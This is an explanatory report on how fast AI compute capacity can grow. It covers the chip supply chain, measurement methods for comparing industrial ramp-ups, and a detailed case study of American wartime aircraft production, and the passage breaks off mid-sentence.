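# Past industrial ramp-ups as a guide to how fast AI compute capacity can grow

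## AI compute capacity and why past ramp-ups are consulted

AI compute capacity is the total computing power of the AI chips installed and running in data centres. Companies use it to train AI models and to run them for customers, and since 2023 it has grown several-fold a year. Many forecasts of AI progress assume this growth will continue. Whether it can depends on factories, specialised machines, buildings and power plants, and other industries have had to expand such things quickly before. American aircraft makers did so in the Second World War, as did telecom companies laying fibre in the late 1990s and shale oil drillers after 2010. A ramp-up is a period like these, in which an industry expands output or capacity much faster than before. Records of past ramp-ups are evidence about how quickly spending produces physical capacity.

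### From wafer to data centre

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, builds the circuits on the wafer and cuts it into small rectangles called dies. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all design AI chips, and nearly all of them send the designs to one foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. TSMC in turn depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features. Each machine weighs about 165 tons, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

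A bare die is of little use without fast memory next to it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the die in a step called advanced packaging. The packaged chips then go into servers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that one standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid has to flow through metal plates fixed to the chips, and the hall needs rows of large chillers outside. The site also needs electricity from the grid or its own gas turbines, with diesel generators as backup. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will use about as much power as the city of Seattle and cost roughly $32 billion.

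A single chip passes through this chain in months. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. The chip then takes about three more months to go into service. Expanding the chain's capacity takes much longer. The time from the decision to build until the new capacity produces is its lead time, and for a chip factory (a "fab") it runs to years. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, said on TSMC's Q1 2026 earnings call that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. A large data centre takes around two years. Power can take longer. Epoch AI estimates, from past projects, that a plant of more than 3 gigawatts takes around five years. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* concludes that the wait for power, much of it spent in queues for permits and grid connections,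 affects a data centre's returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do.

Every chip needs all of these things, so production "scales only as fast as the slowest link", as Epoch AI puts it. A surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. For example, chips without power sit unused in a warehouse.

### Units and terms

AI chips differ so much in performance that counting them is misleading. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines it by the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform per second, which is 1,979 trillion for the H100. Nvidia's later GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, and Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion operations per second, counts as about 0.66. The unit leaves out memory speed and the links between chips, which matter a good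 deal when a model is answering users. According to a November 2026 finding on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so growth in H100-equivalents can understate growth in useful work.

A stock is the amount that exists at a moment, such as the AI chips installed worldwide at the end of 2025. A flow is the amount added or produced over a period, such as the chips shipped during 2025. The two can grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while the amount newly installed was 2.7 times that of 2024.

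The growth multiple is this year's quantity divided by last year's. TSMC's advanced packaging lines could handle about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025, using the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges. The growth multiple was therefore 2.6x in 2024 and 1.9x in 2025. A growth multiple of g corresponds to a doubling time of 12 × log 2 / log g months, so a quantity that grows 2.5x a year doubles about every nine months. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is equivalent to growing 3.3x a year.

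A forecaster who watches only the total installed compute will notice a stall in chip production late, because the stock keeps growing after production levels off. If the flow of new compute grows 2.5x every year and no chips retire, the latest year's flow makes up 60% of the stock, and the latest two years' make up 84%. If production then stays level, the stock still grows 1.6x in the first year and about 1.4x in the second.

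Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, machines and chips. TSMC spent $101 billion on these from 2023 through 2025. As of October, it planned to spend $60–64 billion in 2026 alone, the Korean journalist Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for inews24. Little of this spending increases chip output in the same year. When Wei listed the new fabs for TSMC's 3-nanometre process in April 2026, the building for the Arizona fab was already finished, but volume production there was not due to start until the second half of 2027. Another fab, in Japan, was due in 2028.

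### Why the rate matters

Arguments that transformative AI will arrive soon usually rely heavily on compute. With more compute, developers can train larger models, run more experiments and run more copies of a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 30 governments and international bodies helped to oversee, that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about 5x a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extrapolates from existing trends and projects that models in 2030 will need 1,000 times the compute of the largest that existed when it was written.

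If AI compute grows 5x a year, a thousandfold increase takes a little over four years. At 2.5x it takes seven and a half, and at 1.5x it takes seventeen. Two forecasters who agree about what AI could do with a given amount of compute may therefore still disagree by more than a decade about when it will do it.

Training compute for the largest models can grow faster than the world's total compute for a while, because a developer can claim a larger share of existing chips. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that a single company holds between 10% and 40% of the world's data centre AI chips. If the total grows 2.5x a year and one company's largest training run is to grow 5x, the company's share has to double every year. That share would reach 100% in a little over three years if it started at 10%, or in about sixteen months if it started at 40%. Longer training runs, or using more of the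 company's own chips for each run, would extend these periods somewhat. After that, training compute for the largest models can grow no faster than the installed total, so the total is the quantity to forecast.

Some of the best-known short-timeline forecasts include a specific growth rate for AI compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years, projects that the world's stock will grow 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. It gets this rate by multiplying 1.35x for better chips by 1.65x for more of them. The rate was not extravagant at the start, since the stock tripled in 2025. Past industrial expansions can be a guide to the second factor, because making more chips requires more wafers, memory and packaging lines, whereas better chips come from design work.

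Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts spending on computing infrastructure at 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. A case study of Anthropic listed there finds that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. But spending is a poor measure of capacity when suppliers have nothing left to sell. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were effectively sold out when Epoch AI examined the chip components market, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even the lithography machines to go in them. When supply is fixed in the short run, more spending raises prices, as it did in 2025 for buyers of memory for phones, cars and game consoles. Prices that high should eventually bring more supply, but it is hard to know how long that will take.

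### Two ways to forecast the limit

One way to estimate how fast AI compute can grow is from how fast comparable things have grown before. Forecasters call this the outside view. They pick a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to base a forecast on, and look at the range of results. To take the inside view, they go through the supply chain item by item and estimate how much of each there could be by a given date.

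A rough estimate of power demand illustrates the inside view. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about two-thirds of the world's total, so the total was around 20 million. At the efficiency of a typical 2025 mix of Nvidia chips, those need some 21 gigawatts. If the stock grows 2.5x a year for five years and chips keep becoming 40% more energy-efficient each year, demand for power will grow about 1.8x a year and reach roughly 380 gigawatts at the end of 2030. All American power plants together produce around 500 gigawatts on average. The calculation shows what would have to be true for growth to continue, but it doesn't prove that growth will stop before then. To estimate how many gigawatts the power industry can add in five years, a forecaster has to look at how many it has added in the past.

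Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, used both methods on the same problem and got different answers. They assumed that robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, making demand enormous, and that capital was no constraint. For the outside view, they collected cases in which a sudden shock had forced up the production of complex goods, such as wartime tanks and fighter planes, synthetic rubber, and drones for the war in Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, the shock had raised the annual growth multiple by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Applied to humanoid robots for three years from the end of 2027, this gave 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. They then looked at factories and parts. Building new factories would take up much of the first year, and the precision gears in robot joints were in short supply. On this basis, 1.5 to 3 million a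 year seemed clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while anything above 15 million would need unusual luck.

Denain and Rivière could infer from past growth rates that expansion on that scale was physically possible, but not that gears would run short. They also couldn't settle whether their cases were too pessimistic, because the commercial prize might be larger than anything in the table, or too optimistic, because wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made. The choice of cases can change the result even within one supply chain. According to Park, TSMC says its total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, or perhaps 1.07x. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Better chips and a larger share of wafers for AI account for much of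 the difference, but a forecaster who treated either number as the only historical rate would go badly wrong.

The inside view can also be wrong, because the lead times it uses often reflect an industry's habits more than physical limits. The builders of xAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1, were told to expect two years and reportedly finished in 122 days. The main constraint can also change. According to Epoch AI's analysis, memory and packaging held back AI chips in 2025, because AI designers were already using over 90% of both and only about 12% of the most advanced wafers. By April 2026, an analyst on TSMC's earnings call said that the company's customers all named wafers as the biggest constraint. Where there is no direct evidence, the inside view still relies on history. Denain and Rivière had to judge how far gear makers could expand under pressure (they settled on 10 to 30 times),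 and the five-year figure for a large power plant is an average of past projects.

How fast AI compute capacity can grow is unsettled. Drawing mostly on item-by-item studies, Bengio and colleagues judge that training compute can keep growing at its present rate until about 2030 if investment holds up. But they also list gaps in the evidence, including whether energy production, chip manufacturing and capital expenditure can keep pace.

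The question is by what multiple installed AI compute can grow each year, for how many years, and what would stop it. Installed compute was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It would reach about 310 million by the end of 2028 if it grew 2.5x a year, but fewer than 70 million if it grew 1.5x a year. Chip sales figures in early 2029 will show which rate was closer. Any slowdown can also be traced to whichever input had a waiting list while the others had spare capacity.

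## How to measure a ramp-up so that cases can be compared

In 2016 the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool collected ten cases of fast change in energy technology and contrasted them with older studies, in which such changes took decades or longer. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet replied in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (2016) that the comparison was unfair, partly because it measured the two groups differently. One of Sovacool's cases was Brazil's switch to flex-fuel cars, which can run on petrol or ethanol. The switch looked almost complete when measured by new car purchases, about 90% of which were flex-fuel by 2009. But in 2010 only 40% of the cars registered in Brazil were flex-fuel, and the Brazilian ethanol they burned supplied only 18% of the energy used in road transport.

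Comparing wartime aircraft output with installed AI chips would be a mistake, because aircraft output is a flow and installed chips are a stock. A fair comparison needs the same procedure for every industry.

### The procedure

1. Choose a physical quantity that the industry had to expand in order to grow, such as aircraft, wafers or gigawatts.
2. Decide whether to measure the flow or the stock, and use the same one for every case in a comparison.
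3. Set a rule for the start and end dates before looking at the growth rates.
4. Compute the average annual growth multiple between those dates, and note the best single year.
5. Record how large the industry was at the start.

The choice of quantity can change the measured length of a ramp-up by decades. Grubler and colleagues list how long American transport technologies took to go from 10% to 90% of their final level. Replacing steam locomotives took 12 years, expanding the railway network took 54, and expanding all transport infrastructure took 80. New locomotives could run on existing track. Similarly, a company that puts new AI chips into an existing hall has an easier job than one that also needs a new hall and a new power plant.

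A workable rule is to start with the last full year before the demand shock, meaning a sudden large rise in what buyers want and will pay for. The period ends with the year in which output first reached its highest level, or with the latest full year if output is still rising. Ending at the highest level makes every industry's growth look as large as possible, so the multiple by which output grew should always be given with the number of years. If two industries both double their output every year, one measured over two years will show a multiple of 4 and one measured over six years will show a multiple of 64.

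### The formulas and an invented example

Three formulas cover most of the arithmetic. Q_start and Q_end are the quantities at the start and end of the period, n is its length in years, and ln is the natural logarithm.

- average multiple = (Q_end / Q_start)^(1/n)
- doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln(multiple)
- stock next year = stock × (1 − retirement rate) + flow

The retirement rate is the share of the stock that wears out or goes out of use in a year.

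Suppose a new industry ships 1 unit in its first year, 2 in its second and 4 in each of the next three, and every unit stays in service.

| Year | Shipments | Multiple of shipments | Stock | Multiple of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 1.57 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 1.36 |

Production stops growing after year 3, yet the stock more than doubles between year 3 and year 5. Over the whole period, shipments grow 1.41x a year on average, equivalent to doubling every two years. The stock grows 1.97x a year on average, equivalent to doubling about every twelve months.

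Retirement limits the stock. If a fifth of it retires each year, the stock in year 5 is 11.2 instead of 15. If shipments stay at 4 a year, the stock can never pass 20, because at that size 4 units retire every year. When the goods last a long time, the stock can also lag far behind the flow. Grubler and colleagues cite catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust. Once regulation required them, all new American cars had one in less than a year, but it took ten years for 80% of the cars on the road to have one and twenty years for 98%.

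The average growth rate has to be compound, as *Uneven development on a global scale*, from the economics textbook CORE Econ, explains. In the example, shipments grew by yearly multiples of 2, 2, 1 and 1, which have a plain mean of 1.5. Four years of growth at 1.5x would bring shipments to about 5 times their starting level, but they only reached 4 times.

A compound average uses only the first and last years. If shipments had fallen back to 1 in year 5, the average multiple would be 1 and would not show the boom. For series that are long enough, the World Bank's *Methodologies* page recommends fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all the yearly values. Many ramp-ups last only four or five years, which is rather short for that. Reporting the best single year alongside the average is cruder, but it at least shows that a boom took place.

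### The logistic curve

No industry grows exponentially for ever. The usual description of how growth tails off is the logistic curve, an S-shaped path that starts exponentially and flattens towards a ceiling:

Q(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Q(t) is the quantity at time t, and L is the ceiling. The early growth rate is k, so the annual multiple at the start is e^k. The midpoint, t0, is the date when the quantity reaches half its ceiling and is rising by the largest amount per year. The growth multiple falls throughout, even while the yearly additions are still increasing, and by t0 the percentage growth rate has dropped to half of k. An industry that starts by growing 2.5x a year has a k of about 0.92 and, on a logistic curve, would take a little under five years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling.

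The curve describes finished ramp-ups better than it predicts the end of current ones. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Wagenvoort (2026) generated artificial growth series with known parameters, added random noise and fitted curves to the early part of each. The estimates of k were about right. The estimates of L were too low on average, even when fitted to the first 30% of the curve, and they varied widely.

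Early in a ramp-up, a tenfold difference in the ceiling has little effect on output. Suppose two industries both start at 1 unit and have the same k, but one has a ceiling of 100 units and the other a ceiling of 1,000. When pure exponential growth would have brought both to 8 units, the first is at about 7.5 and the second at about 7.9. An error of a few per cent in the data would hide that difference.

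Real industries also deviate from the S-curve. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) found that wind and solar power grew erratically in most countries at first, then took off and accelerated briefly. The acceleration ended when they supplied only about 3% of electricity, and was followed by a long period of steadier growth with pulses up and down. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026) argues that S-curves are best treated as empirical regularities and that careless use of them makes uncertain outcomes look inevitable. The average multiple is a safer basis for comparing cases because it doesn't depend on a guess about the ceiling.

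Durations read off a logistic curve also depend on conventions. The rapid-growth phase of Levinson's artificial curve in *The ‘b’s’ Knees* lasts about seven and a half years by one common rule and twelve and a half by the 10%-to-90% rule. Grubler and colleagues object that Sovacool stopped measuring when a technology reached 25% of its market, whereas the older studies continued to 50%, and they say that this halved the durations. On a logistic curve, stopping at 25% instead of 50% exactly halves the duration if measurement starts at 10%, but shortens it by only about a quarter if measurement starts at 1%.

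### Ways to get the wrong answer

Very small industries often have very high growth rates. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months, or 4x a year. Production of robotic arms, an established product with 570,000 made that year, was growing about 1.09x a year. If the humanoid trend continued to 2031, factories would be making about 75 million a year. Denain and Rivière doubt that it will, partly because most current buyers want the robots for research or marketing rather than work.

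A small industry can also grow by buying parts from suppliers that already serve larger ones. By Denain and Rivière's figures, the world's output of the scarcest gears would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if robot makers got all of it. Humanoid production could therefore double almost five times, over two and a half years, before anyone had to expand gear production. This kind of growth is redirection, which takes existing supply from other buyers without adding to the total. It is a poor guide to how fast the industry could grow once it had outgrown its suppliers. Grubler and colleagues cite earlier work that fits this pattern, in which new energy technologies grew about 26% a year for two decades, until they supplied around 1% of the world's energy, and then slowed.

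Unit counts can be misleading for other products, as they are for AI chips. In a count of wartime aircraft, for example, a light trainer counts the same as a heavy bomber. A table comparing ramp-ups therefore needs separate columns for the number of units and the size or performance of each.

Money is a worse measure, because prices move most during a shortage. The World Bank calculates growth in money values at constant prices, but a general price index doesn't correct for a jump in the price of one product. If spending on memory chips doubles while their price rises by half, buyers get only a third more memory. When prices fall, spending understates growth.

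National figures can differ greatly from world figures. When Grubler and colleagues wrote, nuclear power was growing fast in China, holding its share in the United States and declining in Germany, and they considered it highly misleading to pick out China alone. A country can also import equipment faster than anyone can build factories to make it, but the world cannot. A small country needs only a few wind farms to show spectacular growth, so Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, measured growth as a share of each country's total electricity supply. They found that countries that started later went through the early stages faster but did not reach higher peak rates. Jakhmola and colleagues conclude that peak growth in the leading countries is a reliable upper bound for the world. The main suppliers of AI compute sell worldwide, so the world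 total is the natural measure, and a fast national case can at most suggest what is possible.

An author with a view to defend can also pick the dates after seeing the data. In the invented example, shipments grew 2x a year from year 1 to year 3, 1.41x a year from year 1 to year 5, and not at all from year 3 to year 5. All three figures are correct. Starting at the moment of takeoff also leaves out the years people spent learning to make the product at all. This early phase lasted 22 years on average across 16 energy technologies, according to a study that Grubler and colleagues cite. It was relatively short for jet aircraft and nuclear power, whose development the Second World War sped up.

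The choice of cases can be biased in the same way, because researchers mostly write about successes. Grubler and colleagues point out that Indonesian households switched quickly to bottled gas for cooking, while repeated programmes in India had produced no comparable change. A list of famous ramp-ups therefore probably overstates how fast industries usually grow when somebody wants them to. This bias matters less if the question is how fast they can grow at best.

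### The case record

Six entries are enough to compare one ramp-up with another.

| Entry | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Demand shock | What changed, when, and how fast the industry was growing before |
| Starting size | Output in the last full year before the shock, and how large that was next to the industry's suppliers |
| Average and peak multiple | The compound average and the best year, with the dates, the unit, and whether the figures are for a flow or a stock and for a country or the world |
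| Lead time | The time from the decision to build until the first new capacity produced |
| Slowest input | The material, machine, skill or permission whose supply limited total output, with dates if it changed |
| End of growth | Whether the buyers, the money or an input gave out |

The comparison includes the growth rate before the shock because some industries were already expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière estimate that American tank production was growing 2.57x a year before the wartime shock and 4.47x after it. For Soviet tank production, the annual rate rose from 1.32x to 1.91x. The American rate after the shock was more than twice the Soviet one, but the shock multiplied the growth rate by about 1.7 in the United States and 1.4 in the Soviet Union, a much smaller gap.

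Published lead times often start and stop at different points. Tesla's Shanghai car factory took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production, which excludes planning and the climb to full output. Ford converted an existing plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, whereas a new plant in a Western country usually takes two years or more. Lead time also helps explain early growth, because any increase in output before the first new plant opens must come from idle capacity, longer shifts, converted factories or redirection, all of which eventually run out.

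How to interpret a growth multiple depends on why the growth ended. According to Denain and Rivière, wartime production dropped sharply as soon as demand disappeared. A ramp-up that stopped because buyers left gives only a lower bound on what suppliers could have done, since they might have kept expanding. One that stopped while customers were still waiting for a scarce input is better evidence of a physical limit. Averaging both kinds would tend to understate how fast supply can grow.

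## American aircraft production, 1938–1945

American factories built 2,141 military aircraft in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of Craven and Cate's official history of the US Army Air Forces (1955). Before the war, skilled mechanics assembled each plane from the floor up, and an order for fifty counted as large. *How to Build 300,000 Airplanes in Five Years* (Potter, 2024) puts the value of the aircraft industry's pre-war output at 3.5% of the car industry's.

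### Output year by year

The military also recorded output by airframe weight, the weight of the planes without their engines. The weights below include spare parts.

| Year | Military aircraft | Multiple | Airframe weight (million lb) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | – | about 17 | – |
| 1940 | 6,086 | 2.8 | 24.6 | about 1.4 |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 3.2 | 90.5 | 3.7 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 2.5 | 314.8 | 3.5 |
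| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8 | 758.8 | 2.4 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 | 1,101.1 | 1.5 |
| 1945 (to August) | 46,001 | – | 580.3 | – |

The weight for 1939 is the least certain number in the table. Potter reports that output by weight rose 64-fold between 1939 and 1944, which is 2.3x a year, or a doubling every ten months. Dividing the 1944 figure by 64 gives about 17 million pounds for 1939. But the number of military planes nearly tripled in 1940 while their weight rose only 1.4x, so the two series may not cover quite the same aircraft.

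Total weight grew faster than the number of planes because the average weight per plane, including spares, rose from about 4,000 pounds in 1940 to more than 11,000 in 1944, as heavy bombers replaced light trainers. The growth multiple also depends on the start year and the definition of an aircraft. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* gives only 921 warplanes for 1939, less than half the official count, which raises the five-year multiple from 45 to 105.

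| Measure | Period | Total multiple | Average a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft, official count | 1939–44 | 45 | 2.1x |
| Military aircraft, starting from 921 | 1939–44 | 105 | 2.5x |
| Military aircraft, official count | 1940–44 | 16 | 2.0x |
| Military and civil aircraft | 1940–44 | 7.5 | 1.7x |
| Airframe weight | 1939–44 | 64 | 2.3x |
| Airframe weight | 1940–44 | 45 | 2.6x |
| Heavy bombers | 1940–44 | 263 | 4.0x |

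The row for military and civil aircraft is low because American factories made 6,785 civil planes in 1940 and none by 1943. Part of the growth in warplanes therefore came from the industry switching from civil planes. The row for heavy bombers is high because the industry made only 61 in 1940. Growth in weight since 1939 is the best single measure because it accounts for the size of the planes and starts before the United States began to rearm on a large scale.

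### Orders, factories and workers

The first large orders came from abroad. In 1938 Britain ordered up to 250 bombers from Lockheed for about $25 million, roughly ten times the company's annual revenue. France paid Pratt & Whitney, one of the two main engine makers, enough in advance to double its factory's floor space. By June 1940 the two governments had committed $72 million to expanding American plants, and their orders had roughly quadrupled American capacity to make aircraft engines. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the official history, this brought forward the peak of American production by as much as a year. That is a historian's judgement, not a calculation, but the lead times of the later factories make it plausible.

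On 16 May 1940, with German armies advancing into France, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year. The industry could then make at most 15,000. Congress voted the money quickly, but it also cut the maximum profit on aircraft contracts from 12% of cost to 8%, and manufacturers refused to sign. They also feared that a short emergency would leave them with surplus factories, whose cost they would have to write off against tax over sixteen to twenty years. Seven weeks after Congress provided $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33.

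In October Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and let companies write off new plants in five years. Many companies and banks still would not take the risk, so the government built most of the factories. Usually the Defense Plant Corporation, a subsidiary of a federal lending agency, paid for a plant and leased it to a manufacturer. Between 1940 and 1945 the government provided 89% of the $3.84 billion that went into aircraft plants. Of the money spent under the army's supervision, 61% went to machinery and equipment and 35% to buildings.

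Some factory buildings went up in 30 days, according to Potter, but a new assembly plant took 18 months on average to produce its first acceptable plane and 31 months to reach full operation. Extending a working plant and bringing it up to its new schedule took about 21 months. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the new combat-plane factories authorised since June 1940 had produced a plane. The growth of 1941, the fastest of the war, therefore came from older plants. Most of these had been running little more than one shift a day when the war began in Europe, and many had since added floor space with foreign money.

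Aircraft makers did not want car companies as competitors, and the car companies were enjoying their best sales since 1929. The car companies said they could convert only 10–15% of their machine tools, which cut and shape metal, to war production. The government halted passenger-car production after January 1942, and by June, 66% of the industry's machine tools were being used for war work. Car makers later built more than half of all the aircraft engines and many airframe parts. Even so, converting a car-engine factory to full production of aircraft engines took about 23 months, as long as building a new engine plant, because both had to wait for special machinery.

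Ford was the only car company to assemble heavy bombers on a large scale. Its Willow Run plant in Michigan delivered its first bomber in September 1942, and a year later army officials seriously proposed that the government take over management of the plant. Production peaked at 428 planes a month in August 1944. By then, Potter writes, the army wanted a larger bomber.

Employment in airframe plants rose from 59,000 in 1940 to 939,000 in 1943, or 2.5x a year. For the whole industry, including suppliers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944) counted no more than 100,000 workers in January 1940 and 2.1 million in late 1943. Few of the recruits had built a plane before, so manufacturers moved to assembly lines and divided the work into simple steps. Managers were harder to find, as the five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500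 employees each at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 each five years later.

### The missed targets

In January 1942 Roosevelt raised the targets to 60,000 planes for that year and 125,000 for 1943. Manufacturers delivered 80% of the first target and 69% of the second. They did worse on the planes that mattered most, delivering 61% of the bombers and fighters Roosevelt had asked for in 1942 and 63% in 1943. Small trainers made up more than a third of all planes in 1942.

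By the middle of 1942 Congress had given the army's air force almost $30 billion, so money was not the obstacle. *Production Planning and Organization* records that officials responsible for production had doubted the targets from the first week. In August 1942 Donald Nelson, who headed the civilian agency in charge of war production, predicted that output would not exceed 48,000 planes that year, and the total was 47,836. His estimate for 1943 was 92,000, about 7% too high. A committee of planners reported in September that reaching 125,000 planes would take up 40% of the country's military production.

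In October Roosevelt accepted a target of 107,000 planes for 1943, and Nelson's agency cut it to 95,000 the following June. The military chiefs kept 107,000 as the official figure because they thought high goals would spur production. High goals also did some harm. For most of 1942 planners ordered materials and equipment for the higher target but never assigned the extra planes to any factory. The resulting surpluses of some parts and materials hindered production of the planes that factories could build.

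### The order of the shortages

Factories and machine tools ran short first, then materials, then labour. Almost every large manufacturer blamed delays on missing machine tools at some point between 1940 and 1943. A bomber plant in Omaha should have had all its tools by January 1942, but it had half of them. By the end of 1942 the industry had most of the tools it needed, and in 1943 the country had a surplus.

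Aluminium then became the main problem, although some companies had been short of it since 1940. Planners had at first badly underestimated how much the aircraft programme would need. Even when the total supply of metal was sufficient, required shapes such as forgings and high-strength sheet could be scarce. Companies made this worse by hoarding. The shortage eased in the summer of 1943, after the government had begun to ration metals across the economy and manufacturers had found better ways to shape aluminium. Aluminium production capacity had more than quadrupled since 1940, and by the end of 1943 the government was cancelling new plants.

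It is less clear how far labour limited production after that. Potter calls labour the last main bottleneck, whereas *The Production Record* treats an overall shortage of workers as debatable but describes a shortage of skilled ones. Turnover was certainly high. In 1942 companies had to hire 2,100 people to increase their workforce by 1,000.

The dates are approximate, partly because the people who explained the delays at the time had interests to defend. In March 1943 the chairman of the Aircraft Production Board blamed a lag in production on poor management, while the army sided with the manufacturers and blamed a lack of materials. Companies were short of experienced managers from the start, so poor management could have held back output throughout.

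### The cost of changing the design

An assembly line works best when the product stays the same, but aircraft designs kept changing as combat revealed faults and new needs. Flight tests also led to 900 design changes to the B-29, the largest American bomber of the war, before large-scale production began. Existing drawings were often inadequate too. When Ford prepared to build the B-24, an earlier heavy bomber, it found that the drawings covered only about 80% of the plane, and it replaced the original 7,500 drawings with more than 20,000.

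The compromise was to build a standard version on the assembly line and alter it afterwards at a modification centre. The first centre opened in Wyoming in January 1942, and 28 operated at some point during the war. Airlines ran many of them. Workers there added armour, guns, radios and fuel tanks, often in the open air. In one case they spent 8,000 hours altering a plane that had taken 9,000 hours to build. Potter estimates that the centres accounted for 25–50% of all the labour that went into military aircraft. That looks too high, since the centres employed little more than 45,000 people at their peak, about 5% as many as the airframe plants.

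Official output therefore included many planes that were not yet ready for combat. In the early years it also included planes that manufacturers had finished on schedule by neglecting spare parts. By the summer of 1941 the army was stripping about a fifth of its new planes for parts to keep others flying.

New designs took even longer than new factories. According to *AAF Aircraft of World War II*, a plane rarely went from first idea to combat in less than three years, and every type the army's air force flew in the war was in production or development before Pearl Harbor. The ramp-up therefore increased the output of existing designs.

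### The learning curve

Workers and managers get better at making a product as they make more of it. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer who later helped plan the wartime expansion, proposed a formula for this. As Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer define Wright's law, the cost of making a given model in a given plant falls as a power function of the number made so far:

cost of plane n = cost of the first plane × n^(−b)

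Each doubling of the total number of planes built cuts the hours of work per plane by the same percentage. Suppose the first plane takes 100,000 hours and each doubling saves 20%, which makes b about 0.32. The second plane takes 80,000 hours, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. The thousandth takes about 10,800, and the plant has to build another thousand to bring that down to about 8,700.

Learning of this kind raises output even if the workforce stays the same, but the effect weakens over time. In the example, the plant would produce nearly twice as many planes a month after one year as after three months with a constant workforce, but it would take until the end of the fourth year for output to nearly double again.

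The labor needed to build a plane fell steeply. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 hours of work for each B-17 bomber in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later. Over the same year, the labor for each P-47 fighter at Republic's plant in Farmingdale, New York, fell from 22,200 hours to 9,100.

These falls do not prove that building more planes made the plants more efficient. The government tended to give orders to the plants it expected to deliver, so efficiency may have caused high output instead. Lafond and colleagues note that people have often treated the learning curve as causal and used it to justify subsidies for young industries.

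### Whether the war raised productivity

Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, separated the two by predicting demand for each production line from the output of the same broad type of plane at all other plants. A line making fighters, for example, counted as facing higher demand when other plants made more fighters. Military strategy determined whether the country needed more bombers, fighters or transport planes, and it changed for reasons unrelated to the efficiency of any one factory. Ilzetzki then measured how productivity changed on lines where demand rose more than elsewhere.

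The data came from monthly reports by 61 plants making 83 models. In the 2023 working-paper version of Ilzetzki's study, a 1% rise in demand increased output per hour by about a third of 1% within a year. Total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, rose by a similar amount. If the same relation held for large changes, a plant facing doubled demand would become about 26% more productive but would still need 59% more labour and capital.

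The gains were largest in plants that were already using their buildings and machines intensively. Their output per hour rose about 60% more than in other plants, and their total factor productivity rose about twice as much. These plants moved more work to subcontractors and kept absenteeism down, and there are signs that they adopted assembly-line methods more quickly. However, intensive use was not randomly assigned. The busiest plants tended to be older, although the difference remained after adjusting for age.

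Ilzetzki also ran the traditional learning-curve calculation on the same data. Production lines that had built more planes were more productive, but they had also been more productive in the preceding year. This suggests that older studies overstated how much plants learned from experience alone.

Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. He found that total factor productivity in American manufacturing fell 1.4% a year from 1941 to 1948, and 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945. The second rate adds up to a fall of almost a fifth in four years. The method is standard growth accounting:

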